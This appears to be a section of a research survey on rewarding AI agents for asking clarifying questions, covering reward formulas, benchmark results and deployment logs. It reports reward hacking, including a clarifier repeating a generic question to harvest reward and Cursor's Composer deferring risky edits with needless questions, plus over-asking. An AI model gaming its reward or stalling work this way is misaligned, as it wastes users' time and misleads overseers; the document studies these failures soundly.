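Preference labels rank replies that a model has already written. In reinforcement learning, the developer has to choose a reward for each attempt at a whole task, and that reward determines whether asking a question was worthwhile.

### What a reward for success alone teaches

The simplest reward is 1 if the finished work is correct and 0 otherwise. Most of the methods in this section use a version of an algorithm called GRPO, in which the agent attempts the same task several times. The algorithm then compares each attempt with the rest of its group:

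advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

A positive advantage makes the actions in that attempt more likely, and a negative one makes them less likely. Suppose an agent attempts the parser task eight times. It guesses null twice, which happens to be right. Once, it asks the developer and then writes null. The other five times, it guesses wrong. The three correct attempts each get an advantage of 1.29, so this group reinforces guessing null twice as much as asking.

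Over many projects with different fallback values, asking should still get a higher average reward than guessing, because it succeeds more often. But the agent has to try asking before it can learn this. If it asks in only 1% of its attempts, 92% of groups of eight attempts contain no question, and in those groups the algorithm can't compare asking with guessing. Li, Wu and Meng (2026), in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, trained a model with 7 billion parameters to answer questions about company accounts, some of them ambiguous. At first, the model never asked for clarification. After training with a reward for the quality of the final answer alone, it asked for clarification on only 8.7% of the ambiguous questions.

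If an agent does ask questions, a reward for success alone does not penalize it for asking too many. In *Training Proactive and Personalized LLM Agents*, Sun, Zhou and colleagues (2025) trained a 36-billion-parameter model to find the functions in a program that need changing, given vague descriptions of the problem. When they rewarded only success, its accuracy rose from 38.6 to 56.8 out of 100, but the share of sessions that took little effort from the simulated user fell from 43.7% to 42.5%.

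Subtracting a fixed penalty *c* for each question would address the problem of unpenalized questions. If success is worth 1 point, the agent would then do best by asking whenever the answer raises its chance of success by more than *c*, which is the value-of-information rule. But a penalty further discourages asking in an agent that already rarely asks. Several researchers have therefore added rewards for asking.

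### Paying for each blocker found

Elfeki and colleagues wanted to train a model to do well on Ask-F1, HiL-Bench's score for questions. They judged it too sparse to use directly, because it gives the agent one number at the end of a long session. Their replacement gives feedback on every question:

reward = 0.3 × (relevant questions) − 0.1 × (irrelevant or repeated questions) + (blockers found / blockers in the task)

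The table compares this reward with Ask-F1 on a task with five blockers.

| What the agent does | Ask-F1 | Training reward |
|---|---|---|
| Asks nothing | 0% | 0 |
| Asks 1 question, finds 1 blocker | 33% | 0.5 |
| Asks 3 questions, finds 3 blockers | 75% | 1.5 |
| Asks 15 questions, finds all 5 blockers | 50% | 1.5 |
| Asks 5 questions, finds 4 blockers | 80% | 1.9 |
| Asks 50 questions, finds 4 blockers | 14.5% | −2.6 |

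The training reward is much harsher than Ask-F1 on the agent that asks 50 questions, but more lenient on the one that asks 15. In a task with four blockers, finding one more adds 0.55 to the reward, 0.3 for the question and 0.25 for the larger share of blockers found. Five wasted questions subtract 0.5, so an agent that needs six tries to find a blocker still gains 0.05. On average, the agent gains from any question with more than about a 15% chance of finding a new blocker (0.1/0.65). Under Ask-F1, an agent that has found three of the four blockers with three questions should ask another only if the chance is above 43%. The training reward therefore favours asking considerably more than Ask-F1 does, although Elfeki and colleagues say it preserves the Ask-F1 objective.

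The reward for relevant questions discourages the agent from never asking. Setting the final term to zero when the agent finds no blockers was meant to do the same, but it has no effect because the share of blockers found is already zero in that case.

The reward does not depend on whether the agent completes the task. An agent that found every blocker but wrote no code would get the full reward, while one that guessed every value correctly would get nothing. Rewarding only task success favors guessing over asking, and this formula has the opposite bias. That is defensible in HiL-Bench, where correct guesses are almost impossible, but in an ordinary project it would reward the agent for asking for a fallback value that it could have found in another file.

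### What the HiL-Bench training achieved

Elfeki and colleagues used this reward to train two versions of Qwen3 32B, an open-weight model, one on SQL tasks and the other on programming tasks. They trained each version on 120 tasks and tested it on 30 others from the same domain. *HiL Bench*, the latest version of their paper, charts the results. The last column gives the score of the version trained on the other domain, read from the chart's labels.

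| Test tasks | Measure | Before training | Trained on the same domain | Trained on the other domain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQL | Ask-F1 | 18% | 46% | 30% |
| SQL | Tasks passed in three attempts | 11% | 24% | – |
| Programming | Ask-F1 | 4% | 21% | 12% |
| Programming | Tasks passed in three attempts | 1% | 7% | – |

The gains in Ask-F1 are fairly convincing because the 30 tasks contain more than 100 blockers. The gains in pass rates amount to about four SQL tasks and two programming tasks, so they could easily have been larger or smaller with a different test set. The higher pass rates are still encouraging because the reward didn't depend on passing.

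In a blog post about their benchmark, *HiL-Bench*, Elfeki, Trinh and colleagues (2026) call the transfer from SQL to programming their most important finding. They conclude that the model learned to detect uncertainty it couldn't resolve, instead of learning rules specific to one domain. But the transfer could also have a simpler explanation. Every task in both domains has three to five blockers, so a model that only learned to ask several specific questions per task would improve on both. Testing the trained models on tasks without blockers would help distinguish the two explanations, but the paper reports no such test.

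The experiment also lacks a comparison between training and other ways of getting the model to ask questions. Trinh and colleagues greatly improved Codex's pass rate just by changing its instructions and tools. Qwen3 32B is a much weaker model and might not benefit as much from such changes, but without that comparison it's hard to say how much of the gain required training.

### Separate rewards for when to ask and what to ask

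CIGAsk, which Li and colleagues published in September 2026, adds two rewards to the one for the final answer. One covers the decision to ask. It depends on whether the dataset's annotators labelled the request as ambiguous:

| | Agent asks at least once | Agent doesn't ask |
|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous request | +0.3 | −0.3 |
| Clear request | −0.3 | 0 |

If the agent estimates that a request is ambiguous with probability *p*, the rewards in this table give an average of 0.6*p* − 0.3 for asking and −0.3*p* for not asking, so asking is better when *p* is above one third. The threshold would be one half if the agent also earned 0.3 for not asking about a clear request, so the zero reward in that case favours asking. These thresholds are approximate because GRPO rescales the rewards within each group and a question also affects the final answer.

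The other reward measures how much the user's reply helped:

information gain = log *P*(correct answer, given the user's reply) − log *P*(correct answer, without the reply)

A frozen copy of the model supplies both probabilities. Li and colleagues limit the gain to between −0.5 and 2, multiply it by 0.3 and assign the result to the question that produced the reply. In the parser example, suppose the frozen model gives null a probability of 0.7 and an empty string 0.3, and the reply raises the probability of the correct answer to 0.99. The question earns about 0.36 if the developer wants an empty string, but only 0.10 if the developer wants null, because null was already likely. Averaged over many developers, this reward resembles the information gain discussed earlier, but it counts only information about the correct answer, so asking which team will maintain the parser would earn nothing.

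Li and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 models with 3 and 7 billion parameters, using GPT-4o to simulate the user. Their main dataset, PACIFIC, has 15,087 training questions about financial tables and text, 16% of them ambiguous. The model first learned to imitate about 1,300 example conversations. It then had five attempts at each question and could ask up to three clarifying questions per attempt. The results below are for the larger model on 1,952 test questions. The answer score, from 0 to 1, measures how much the wording of the model's answer overlaps with that of the correct answer.

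| Method | Answer score | Asks when ambiguous | Asks when clear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions to choose whether to ask | 0.481 | 33% | 41% |
| Imitation only | 0.581 | 0% | 0% |
| Reward for the answer only | 0.683 | 9% | 4% |
| Answer and information gain | 0.736 | 17% | 4% |
| Answer and ambiguity reward | 0.744 | 76% | 17% |
| All three (CIGAsk) | 0.795 | 87% | 26% |

The ambiguity reward accounts for most of the increase in asking. Adding information gain improved the answers the model gave after asking, raising their score from 0.700 to 0.768. CIGAsk also beat the published scores of two earlier methods on the same base models. It scored 0.709 against 0.681 for ACT, Chen and colleagues' method, and 0.774 against 0.726 for SGP, which is based on self-play. The tests weren't identical, so these margins are rough.

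CIGAsk asks for clarification on about 26% of clear questions. Because clear questions are far more common than ambiguous ones, they make up about 61% of the questions it asks about, if the test set has the same mix as the training set. When Li and colleagues applied the method to Gemma-2-9B, the model asked for clarification on about 81% of ambiguous questions and only 3% of clear ones. Users would probably prefer that version, and its answer score was nearly as high, at 0.774.

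Each result comes from a single training run, and the method seems sensitive to its settings. Changing the ambiguity reward from 0.3 to either 0.1 or 0.5 lowered the answer score to about 0.70, a bigger drop than removing information gain caused. Li and colleagues compared these values on the same test questions they used for their headline results, so the score of 0.795 is probably somewhat too high.

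### A small model that asks on the agent's behalf

Deng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain*, a paper from the ICML machine-learning conference, left the agent unchanged and trained a separate model to ask its questions. After each of the agent's tool calls, this clarifier reads the session and either asks the user something or stays silent. Its reward is

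*R* = (1/*L*) × [log *P*(goal, given the session, question and reply) − log *P*(goal, given the session)]

where the goal is a written statement of what the user wants and *L* is its length in tokens, the word fragments that language models process. Staying silent earns exactly 0.

In one example, a customer wants to exchange size 6 sneakers for grey leather ones in size 10 and pay with a particular gift card. Asking whether the customer still wants the grey pair earns −0.05, because the reply adds nothing. Asking how the customer wants to pay reveals the gift card number and earns 0.65. That reward means each token of the goal became about 1.9 times as probable on average.

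Deng and colleagues trained the clarifier, a very small model called Qwen3-1.7B, on 2,676 decision points from retail sessions in τ-bench, the customer-service benchmark. They tested it with five agents on 115 new retail tasks and on 50 tasks from the airline domain, which it hadn't trained on.

The agents' average success rate was 23.6% without a clarifier, 23.0% with an untrained Qwen3-8B clarifier, and 27.3% with the trained clarifier, which is several times smaller than Qwen3-8B. The trained clarifier also asked fewer questions, 1.2 per task instead of 2.6. Most of the gain came from the airline tasks, where the success rate rose by an average of 5.4 points, or fewer than three tasks out of 50. On the retail tasks, the average gain was 1.4 points.

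The average also includes a case where training made almost no difference to success. DeepSeek-V3.2 improved the most of the five agents, from 33.3% to 39.7%, but it reached 39.6% with the untrained Qwen3-8B. In that case, training did reduce the number of questions the customer had to answer, from 2.7 to 0.7. The weaker Qwen3-8B agent succeeded only 18% of the time even when the simulated customer explained everything in the opening message, so missing information wasn't its main obstacle.

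Deng and colleagues also tried two other rewards with this agent, and both did worse than no clarifier on airline tasks. The success rate there was 14.3% with no clarifier and 17.3% with information gain. The first alternative used a language model to judge the quality of each question. It matched information gain on retail, but its success rate on airline tasks was only 8.0%. The second used the probability of the goal after the reply without subtracting the probability before it, which gives the clarifier credit for things the session had already made obvious. It scored 10.0% on airline tasks.

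The information-gain reward does not penalize asking. Any question that makes the goal even slightly more probable earns more than not asking, so the number of questions stays low only if useless replies make the goal slightly less probable, as in the sneaker example.

### Charging for the user's effort

Sun and colleagues do set a price, and it depends on how hard the question is to answer. Their method, called PPP, rewards the agent for completing the task, for sparing the user effort, and for following the user's preferences about how to communicate. The simulated user has the original, precise version of the request and sorts the agent's questions into three levels:

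| Effort | What the question requires | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Something stated in the precise request | +0.05 for the session if every question is low-effort |
| Medium | Something the user doesn't know, so they think about it and can't answer | −0.1 per question |
| High | Extra work, such as reading documentation or looking through code | −0.5 per question |

Since a perfect result is worth 1 point, the agent should ask a high-effort question only if it expects the answer to improve the result by more than half a point. Low-effort questions carry no penalty, no matter how many the agent asks.

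The algorithm also counts any total below 0 as 0 when scoring an attempt. An agent that was going to fail anyway therefore loses little or nothing by asking the user to search the code, so the penalties matter mainly when the agent is already doing well.

The researchers trained Seed-OSS-36B on locating functions and on web research, with GPT-5-Nano as the user. One in 13 of the training requests was precise, so the agent also saw cases where it didn't need to ask. They tested it on vague requests for 488 coding problems and 100 research questions. A session counts as low-effort only if every question took the user little effort to answer. If the agent gives a wrong answer without asking anything, the session counts as high-effort, because the user has to find and fix the mistake.

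| Model | Coding score | Low-effort coding sessions | Research score | Low-effort research sessions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, no extra training | 55.8 | 36.6% | 22.5 | 43.2% |
| Seed-OSS-36B before training | 38.6 | 43.7% | 18.2 | 37.6% |
| Trained on success alone | 56.8 | 42.5% | 25.5 | 39.6% |
| Trained without effort charges | 53.4 | 37.8% | 23.0 | 44.8% |
| Full PPP training | 56.3 | 75.6% | 26.6 | 47.7% |

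On the coding task, the effort penalties doubled the share of low-effort sessions and didn't lower the score. On the research task, they made little difference. With the penalties, questions per coding session rose from 0.5 to 1.2 during training, and nearly all were low-effort. Without them, the agent asked more and more medium- and high-effort questions.

Training on locating functions also raised the success rate on the full task of fixing the code from 29% to about 36% when requests were vague. When requests were precise, the rate fell slightly, from 55.8% to about 53%.

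The user's replies can also set the penalty. *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (Zhou, Xi et al., 2026) describes an agent that interviews someone about a website they want and then writes a requirements document. The questions are multiple choice or ranking, and the user can always reply that they don't care. The penalty is the share of questions that get this reply, so if three out of 20 do, the reward is −0.15. The developer can calculate this without knowing the right answers.

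With simulated users, training Qwen3-30B-A3B on this penalty alone raised the share of the user's requirements that appeared in the document from 52.7% to 53.6%. Adding a reward based on the finished document raised it to 55.9%. The interviews also became shorter. Both gains were small. Unlike PPP's penalties, this one ignores effort, so the agent is not penalized for a question the user cares about, however long it takes to answer.

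### Failures that researchers observed

Deng and colleagues report the clearest case of an agent exploiting its reward. In early experiments, they used τ-bench's normal simulated customer, which tries to be cooperative. The clarifier soon learned to keep asking some version of "Is there any additional information you would like to provide?" The customer responded by revealing the next part of the goal, so the question earned a high reward every time, but the clarifier learned nothing about what was missing. The researchers then switched to a stricter customer for training, which answers vague questions with "No, that's all."

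A simulated user that often answers wrongly also damages training, because the agent learns that asking is useless. When Li and colleagues replaced GPT-4o with a 3-billion-parameter model as the simulated user, CIGAsk's answer score fell from 0.795 to 0.677, and the agent asked about only 46% of ambiguous questions. In a check of eight cases, the small model's reply matched the user's intended meaning only once. In one case, when asked which expense it meant, it answered research and development instead of selling and administrative costs. A 7-billion-parameter simulator got all eight cases right, and training with it worked almost as well as with GPT-4o.

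Some agents learned to write text that only looks like a question. Without the ambiguity reward, CIGAsk's model sometimes wrote a question and answered it itself before the user could reply, and sometimes restated the request without asking anything. These failures were about twice as common as with the full method, which also deducts 0.3 for a malformed question.

A reward can also fail if the model being trained calculates it. When Li and colleagues measured information gain with the current model instead of a frozen copy, the answer score fell to 0.607 and the model asked for clarification on only 23% of ambiguous questions. They attribute this to the scoring changing as the model did. But Deng and colleagues' clarifier also scores its own questions this way, and its training was stable. Freezing the scorer is therefore a sensible precaution, but it may not always be necessary.

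Agents asked too many questions in both CIGAsk and PPP. In CIGAsk, they asked about requests that were already clear. In PPP, they over-asked when the researchers removed the effort penalties, and the fully trained agent also over-asked when people used it.

### Failures that the rewards make likely

Other problems follow from how the rewards work, but nobody has yet reported seeing them in a trained agent.

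The agent trained on HiL-Bench saw only incomplete requests, so it may look for three to five gaps in every task. It may also learn to phrase questions to suit the model that plays the collaborator. That model gives at most one answer per question, so the agent would get more reward by splitting a natural two-part question into two messages, though a human colleague would rather get one.

CIGAsk gives the same ambiguity reward for any question asked in response to an ambiguous request, so an agent could ask something pointless and still receive a reward of 0.3, although the information-gain reward should discourage this. The agent will also learn the annotators' idea of ambiguity. Li and colleagues warn that it may therefore work less well for people who phrase things differently from those in the dataset.

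Deng and colleagues' reward spreads credit over every token of the goal. A long gift card number contains many tokens that the model can't predict, while a fallback value of null is a single word. The clarifier could learn to prefer questions with long, unpredictable answers, even when a one-word answer matters more to the result.

In PPP, the agent could ask many easy questions without being penalized. An agent trained to avoid indifferent replies could ask only about things everyone cares about, such as whether the website should be secure, which would reduce its penalty without teaching it anything new.

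### Where human judgement comes in

None of these methods has a person rate the agent's questions during training. People made the important judgements beforehand, when they built the tasks and chose the numbers in the reward.

| Method | What people supplied | Who set the price of a bad question | People used the trained agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| HiL-Bench | The blockers, their answers and several rounds of review | The researchers | No |
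| CIGAsk | Correct answers and ambiguity labels | The researchers, after trying three values | No |
| Information gain (Deng and colleagues) | The customers' goals and rules for a strict simulated customer | Nobody | No |
| PPP | Tasks with known solutions and definitions of effort | The researchers | Yes, 33 people |
| Indifferent replies (Zhou, Xi and colleagues) | Real websites, which a language model turned into requirements | The simulated user, through its replies | No |

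The penalty for asking varies widely. On a HiL-Bench task with four blockers, an agent loses about 5% of the maximum reward of 2.2 for a wasted question. In CIGAsk, it loses 30% of the reward for a perfect answer if it questions a clear request. In PPP, it loses nothing, 10% or 50% of the reward for a perfect result, depending on how much effort the question takes to answer. None of these penalties is based on measurements of how much real users mind being asked.

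PPP is the only one of the five with evidence about how people respond to the trained agent. Sun and colleagues recruited 33 people with programming experience, who worked on 100 coding tasks with each of three agents. The participants could see the full problem description and the correct fix, which made it easier for them to answer questions. Zhou, Xi and colleagues had one non-expert work through ten cases, but with GPT-5 rather than the model they had trained.

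Participants gave the PPP agent an average overall score of 3.75, compared with 3.45 for the same model before training and 3.79 for GPT-5. The PPP agent asked at least one question in 98% of sessions, and participants thought the number of questions was about right in 79%. They often said that the other two models asked too few. Training barely changed the share of problems the agent resolved (70% before, 71% after), so participants seem to have liked the way it communicated.

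But the PPP agent also asked more high-effort questions than the other two, although its simulated user had recorded almost none during training. Some participants complained of excessive or generic questions, and of an agent that repeated itself when they couldn't supply a detail. Sun and colleagues partly attribute this to the simulated user's inaccurate estimates of how much effort a question takes. The study didn't include a version trained without effort penalties, so we can't tell whether the penalties reduced users' work.

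## Learning from people who use deployed agents

Once an agent is deployed, its developer can observe people using it for their own work. These people lose time when the agent asks a pointless question and bear the consequences when it guesses the wrong fallback value. The log of their replies, corrections and abandoned sessions provides feedback without the developer having to hire anyone. But the log records only what followed the agent's choice, so when the agent guessed, it doesn't show what would have happened if the agent had asked.

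### The signals in a log

Most users never press a rating button, so developers have to infer what they thought from what they did.

| Signal | What it can show | What else could explain it |
|---|---|---|
| An answer to a question | The user knew the fact | People also answer questions they find pointless |
| "No preference", or no answer | The question may not have been worth asking | The user didn't understand it or was away |
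| An interruption | The agent was heading the wrong way, perhaps because it hadn't asked | The agent was slow |
| A correction | The agent guessed wrong | The agent understood the request but made a mistake, or the user had a new idea |
| An edit to the finished work | The value the user wanted | The user was tidying up |
| Acceptance | The result looked good enough to keep | The user didn't check it |
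| Abandonment | The user gave up on the agent | The user already had what they needed |
| A rating | The user's overall opinion | One score covers both the question and the result |

If the agent wrongly guesses an empty string for the parser and the developer accepts it, the log looks the same as it would after a correct guess. The resulting false records may turn up weeks later, in a session that nobody connects with the first.

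*The Verification Horizon*, a June 2026 report by the Qwen Team on rewards for coding agents, shows how uneven these signals are. A language model labelled 535,737 rounds of conversation between a company's senior engineers and a coding assistant. It classed 76.6% of the engineers' replies as neutral, 20.0% as negative and 3.5% as positive, not counting opening requests. When the assistant did well, the engineers usually just moved on to the next request. Misunderstandings accounted for 21.1% of the negative replies, or about 4% of all replies.

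The labelling model also judged whether each complaint was fair, and counted it as unreasonable if the assistant had followed its instructions correctly. This protects the assistant from blame for a user's bad mood, but it could hide cases where the assistant should have asked a question. If a developer never mentioned the fallback value and then complains that the agent used an empty string, the complaint may be unfair, but it is still good evidence that the agent should have asked.

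### When Claude Code stops and when users stop it

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) used Claude to classify 500,000 interactive Claude Code sessions. Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, and more often than users interrupted it. Anthropic grouped the most common reasons for each kind of stop, so the shares below don't add up to 100%.

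| Why Claude Code stopped | Share | Why users interrupted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| To let the user pick an approach | 35% | To correct Claude or add technical details it lacked | 32% |
| To obtain test results or other diagnostics | 21% | Claude was taking too long, stuck or doing too much | 17% |
| To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% | They had enough help to continue alone | 7% |
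| To request credentials or access | 12% | They wanted to take the next step themselves | 7% |
| To get approval before acting | 11% | To change the requirements | 5% |

Only 13% of the stops were explicitly about an incomplete request. Some of the stops that offered a choice between approaches were probably clarifying questions too, but others may have asked users to make decisions they would rather have left to the agent. Among the interruptions, the 32% that supplied context or corrections are the most likely to show that the agent should have asked a question. But a correction can also follow a coding error that no question would have prevented.

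New users, with around 10 sessions, interrupted Claude Code in 5% of turns, and more experienced users in about 9%. This doesn't mean that the agent served experienced users worse, because the two groups tend to supervise it differently. By default, Claude Code needs approval for each action, so a new user can stop a bad action by refusing it. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without approvals in roughly 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% among users with 750 sessions. Without approvals, users have to interrupt the agent to step in. The same wrong guess can therefore be logged as a refusal or an interruption, depending on the user's settings.

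Anthropic warns that Claude may not stop at the right moments, that some of its questions may be unnecessary, and that features such as Plan Mode may affect how often it asks. Claude's higher rate of questions on complex tasks is consistent with good judgement, but an agent that asked at random moments could also ask more on complex tasks because they take longer. The data come from late 2025 and early 2026, so they describe older models.

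### Incomplete requests in ordinary conversations

A larger body of evidence on incomplete requests comes from chat. In *Human–AI Collaboration at Scale*, Shao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) studied 249,834 Claude.ai conversations from April and May 2026. The Stanford researchers designed the questions, and Anthropic ran them through a tool in which Claude reads each conversation and answers the questions about it. Anthropic announced early results in August, and the paper followed in November.

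Friction, meaning anything that slowed the user's progress, occurred in 49.7% of the conversations studied. An incomplete request was the only source of friction in 18.8% of those conversations. In another 42.0%, the user left something out and the model then misread the request. Incomplete requests therefore contributed to about 61% of the conversations with friction, or 30% of all conversations.

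Claude shouldn't necessarily have asked a question in each of those cases. In a chat, a wrong first answer may take seconds to correct, and seeing it can help people work out what they want. The definition of friction also includes "clarification loops", so a conversation in which Claude asked a useful question could count as having friction. Training a model to minimise friction might therefore discourage good questions as well as bad guesses. Shao and colleagues partly deal with this by separating productive friction, which leads to clarification, refinement or learning, from friction that only causes confusion or delay.

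Users' responses to friction are useful evidence of what was missing. In 49.7% of conversations with friction, users repaired the problem directly, for example by supplying more information or correcting the output, and 61.8% of those conversations ended productively. A repair message often contains information the agent could have asked for. In another 22.3%, users reworded or repeated the request. Some users left the agent to resolve the problem, giving only a terse command or selecting "no preference".

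These labels call for caution because the researchers tuned the instructions for each label on only ten public conversations, until Claude's labels matched their own. Anthropic's *Appendix to "Enabling independent research on how people use Claude"* (2026) also warns that Claude will find a problem in any conversation if a question requires it to name one. The Stanford team reduced this risk by first asking the model which conversations contained friction. The sample excludes Claude Code and Anthropic's other agent products, where a wrong guess can do more damage before anyone sees it.

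Other chat logs suggest that models contribute to the problem by asking too few questions. *Navigating Rifts in Human-LLM Grounding* analysed WildChat, Bing Chat and a third dataset, and found that language models were three times less likely than people to ask for clarification.

### Comparing asking with guessing

The obvious way to learn from a log is to compare sessions in which the agent asked with sessions in which it didn't. But agents ask more on hard tasks, and this can make good questions look harmful. Suppose a log contains 1,000 easy tasks and 1,000 hard ones:

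| | Easy tasks | Hard tasks | All sessions in the log |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share in which the agent asks | 10% | 60% | 35% |
| Success after asking | 92% | 60% | 65% |
| Success after guessing | 90% | 40% | 75% |

Asking helps on both easy and hard tasks, but sessions with questions have a success rate 10 points lower overall because most of them involve hard tasks. The developer could compare sessions with and without questions separately for easy and hard tasks. This works only if the difficulty labels capture everything that influenced the agent's choice to ask, and an agent may ask because of an oddity in the code that the labels don't reflect.

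Recording the agent's best guess before each question would provide part of the missing comparison. If the agent guessed null and the developer answers "null", the question didn't change the result. Over many sessions, these matches show how often the agent's questions were unnecessary. They don't cover the gaps the agent didn't ask about.

To learn about those, the developer can randomise the choice on tasks where a mistake does little harm:

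1. When the agent finds a gap, it records its best guess and the question it would ask.
2. A separate check confirms that the user can easily see and undo a wrong guess.
3. A random draw decides whether the agent asks or acts on the guess, and the system stores the probability it used.
4. The developer measures the same outcomes in both groups, including errors, later corrections and the user's total time.

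The two groups now differ only by chance, apart from the question itself. In the example above, success would be 76% with questions and 65% without, so the developer would correctly find that asking adds 11 points on average. Detecting a five-point difference takes about 1,600 sessions per group, which is expensive in a paid study but easy for a popular product to collect.

The draw can be uneven. For example, the agent could ask in only 20% of cases to limit interruptions. If the developer varies the probability of asking, *e*, by kind of task, the average weights each session in which the agent asked by 1/*e* and each of the others by 1/(1 − *e*). With *e* = 0.2, those weights are 5 and 1.25.

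Randomising each decision about whether to ask measures the immediate effect of one question. It can't show whether people tire of questions over several weeks, because every user gets a mixture of asking and not asking. To measure that, the developer has to assign each user to a version that asks more or one that asks less, and count how many leave in each group.

The name of a temporary file would qualify for this experiment, but the parser wouldn't, because a wrong fallback value can do damage before anyone notices. Results from safer tasks can still help with riskier ones. The developer can take the measurements of how often guesses are wrong and how long answers take, and combine them with a separate estimate of the damage that a wrong parser would do. This assumes that the agent guesses about equally well on both kinds of task, which the recorded guesses can help to check.

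None of the deployment studies in this section randomises the choice between asking and acting.

### Turning logs into training data

The Qwen Team trained models directly on the engineers' reactions. It decided against first training a reward model to predict them, because a stronger agent would learn to exploit the differences between the prediction and what users really want. Its method, Span-KTO, treats everything the assistant did in response to one user message as a unit, or span, and calculates

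*r* = log *P*(span, under the model in training) − log *P*(span, under the original model)

Training pushes *r* above a running average when the user reacted positively and below it when they reacted negatively. The model imitates the neutral spans.

This improved the model's score on SWE-bench Verified to 59.8%, compared with 54.2% after imitating all the logged responses equally. SWE-bench has nobody to answer questions, so this gain can't come from asking better ones. On an internal benchmark, the model's score rose from 14.8% to 28.1%. Discarding the responses that users disliked made imitation worse, because those responses also contained useful work.

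Training on developers' replies could make the agent ask more or less often. If the agent asks about the fallback value and the developer replies "null", the reply would probably count as neutral, and the model would imitate the question whether or not it was necessary. If the agent writes an empty string and the developer objects, training makes that code less likely. But the objection doesn't make a question more likely, so the model could just as well learn to guess null.

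*Echo* (Dong, Liang and colleagues, 2026) describes a code completion system that learns from the code developers at Tencent Cloud finally keep. When the system makes a suggestion, it records the text before and after the cursor. It then tracks the code between them until the developer moves to another file or changes the surrounding text. A language model shortens the result to a suitable length, and the completion model is trained to produce it from the original context. The share of suggestions that developers accepted rose from 25.7% to 35.7%.

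Training on the developer's final code makes sense for code completion, which never asks questions. The final code shows what the suggestion should have been, and many corrections reflect conventions that the model can learn. But the same method could teach an agent to guess. Suppose the developer changes an empty string to null for a reason that appears nowhere in the project. Training the agent to write null from the original request rewards it for guessing a fact it could not have known. Andukuri and colleagues saw something similar when they trained on ideal responses and their model began to invent users' preferences. The developer's edit would be more useful as a sign that the agent should have asked a question.

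*Learning When and How to Intervene* (2026) comes closer to this idea. It labels 6,923 moments just before a coding agent acts, according to whether an intervention is needed. About a third come from *SWE-chat* (2026), a collection of real sessions between developers and coding agents. In failed sessions, the labelled moments include the points where an error began to spread. A developer could label missing questions the same way. However, a lucky guess leaves no error to find, so in hindsight a question would seem unnecessary.

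Logs can also make simulated users more realistic. *Aligning Autoresearch* (Li, Jin and colleagues, October 2026) uses SWE-chat to build user models in two parts. The first is a general set of instructions for playing a developer. A language model compares the simulated user's next message with what the real user wrote, and an optimiser revises the instructions to reduce the difference. The second is a profile of each user, based on how vague their requests are, how often they push back and how often they change their requirements. The researchers then generate more profiles, using only combinations of traits found in real users.

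These simulated users turn fully specified coding tasks into conversations in which the requirements emerge gradually. The method keeps a conversation only if the model it will train succeeds at most 40% of the time and a stronger model at least 70%. On SWE-Together, a test based on 109 tasks from real sessions, training on these conversations raised the success rate of Qwen3.5-27B from 34.9% to 38.5%. Training on the original tasks without conversations lowered it to 27.1%.

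The benefit of using real logs was less clear. Li, Jin and colleagues replaced the learned user models with one fixed set of instructions when training a smaller, 4-billion-parameter model. Its success rate fell only from 20.6% to 20.2%. The share of tasks it solved reliably fell more, from 16.5% to 12.8%, a difference of about four tasks. Training also increased how often the simulated users had to correct the agent. The larger model went from 2.91 to 3.44 per task on a measure that counts each correction as 1 and each nudge as 0.2.

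The method also doesn't teach a model when to ask. The model in training writes only the last reply, after the user has revealed everything, and automatic tests score the code, so a question at that point would earn no reward. The model can still learn to use information that arrives over several messages.

### When live rewards led a model to ask

Cursor goes further and trains its Composer model on live traffic. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, March 2026) describes a cycle of about five hours in which the company collects users' responses to the current version, converts them into rewards, updates the model and tests it for regressions. Unlike the rewards in research settings, these come from people doing their own work.

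Part of the reward depended on Composer's edits. Composer learned to put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions, because it couldn't lose points for code it hadn't written. Jackson and colleagues say they want Composer to ask about ambiguous requests, but because of a quirk, the reward never began to discourage questions. Without a fix, the rate of editing would have dropped sharply. They noticed the change through monitoring and altered the reward to stabilise the model's behaviour.

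They don't give the formula, but a simple one would have the same flaw. Suppose an edit earns 1 point if the user keeps it and loses 1 if the user rejects it, and a reply without an edit earns 0. An edit with a 40% chance of being kept then earns −0.2 on average, so the model scores higher by asking a question, even one that doesn't help with the edit, such as which team will maintain the parser. After the user answers, the model faces the same choice, and another question still scores higher than a risky edit. One solution would be to score the whole session and subtract points for the user's effort, as PPP does.

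Jackson and colleagues argue that this kind of exploitation is harder to get away with in a real product than in a simulation, because real users are less forgiving. That is plausible for failures that users can see, but in this case the company's monitoring exposed the problem. The post tracks the rate of editing but doesn't report how many questions users received or how many were useful.

In the company's own tests of Composer 1.5 with live training, edits were 2.28% more likely to persist in the user's code, and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%. Both measures depend on what users notice. If a developer overlooks a wrong fallback value, the edit persists, the developer doesn't complain, and the model is rewarded for a bad guess.

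Training for approval could also distort the questions an agent asks. Zheng and colleagues found that people who have answered questions accept more of an agent's errors, so rewarding acceptance could favour questions that don't improve the work. Developers can reduce this risk by checking a random sample of accepted work for errors and by waiting longer before assigning the reward. Waiting helps only if someone discovers the error and it can be traced to the session.

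### Whose sessions end up in the data

The people in an agent's logs aren't a random sample of its potential users. *SWE-chat* had more than 229,000 user prompts by September 2026, but they come from open-source developers who work in public repositories and choose to install a logging tool. The Qwen Team's engineers were senior staff at one company. Such users may be able to answer an agent's questions more often than beginners can, which would make asking look more valuable than it is for other users.

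An agent that asks too many questions can drive away the users who dislike them, leaving those users underrepresented in later data. Suppose 30 of 100 users dislike an agent's questions, and half of those 30 stop using it. The share of remaining users who dislike the questions falls from 30% to about 18%, although the agent hasn't improved. Correcting this bias requires contacting people who left. Heavy users also distort the results, because they contribute more sessions than people who try the agent once. Weighting each user equally fixes this.

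Privacy protections limit what researchers can check. In the Stanford study, researchers saw only counts and short descriptions of groups of conversations, and Anthropic dropped groups below a minimum size. Privacy specialists at Imperial College London spent up to two weeks trying to identify users from the results and failed. But Anthropic's *Enabling independent research* (2026) acknowledges that misleading categories are hard to catch when nobody can read the conversations. Researchers also can't check whether an agent asked a particular question at the right moment. SWE-chat provides individual sessions that researchers can read, but only from people willing to share them.

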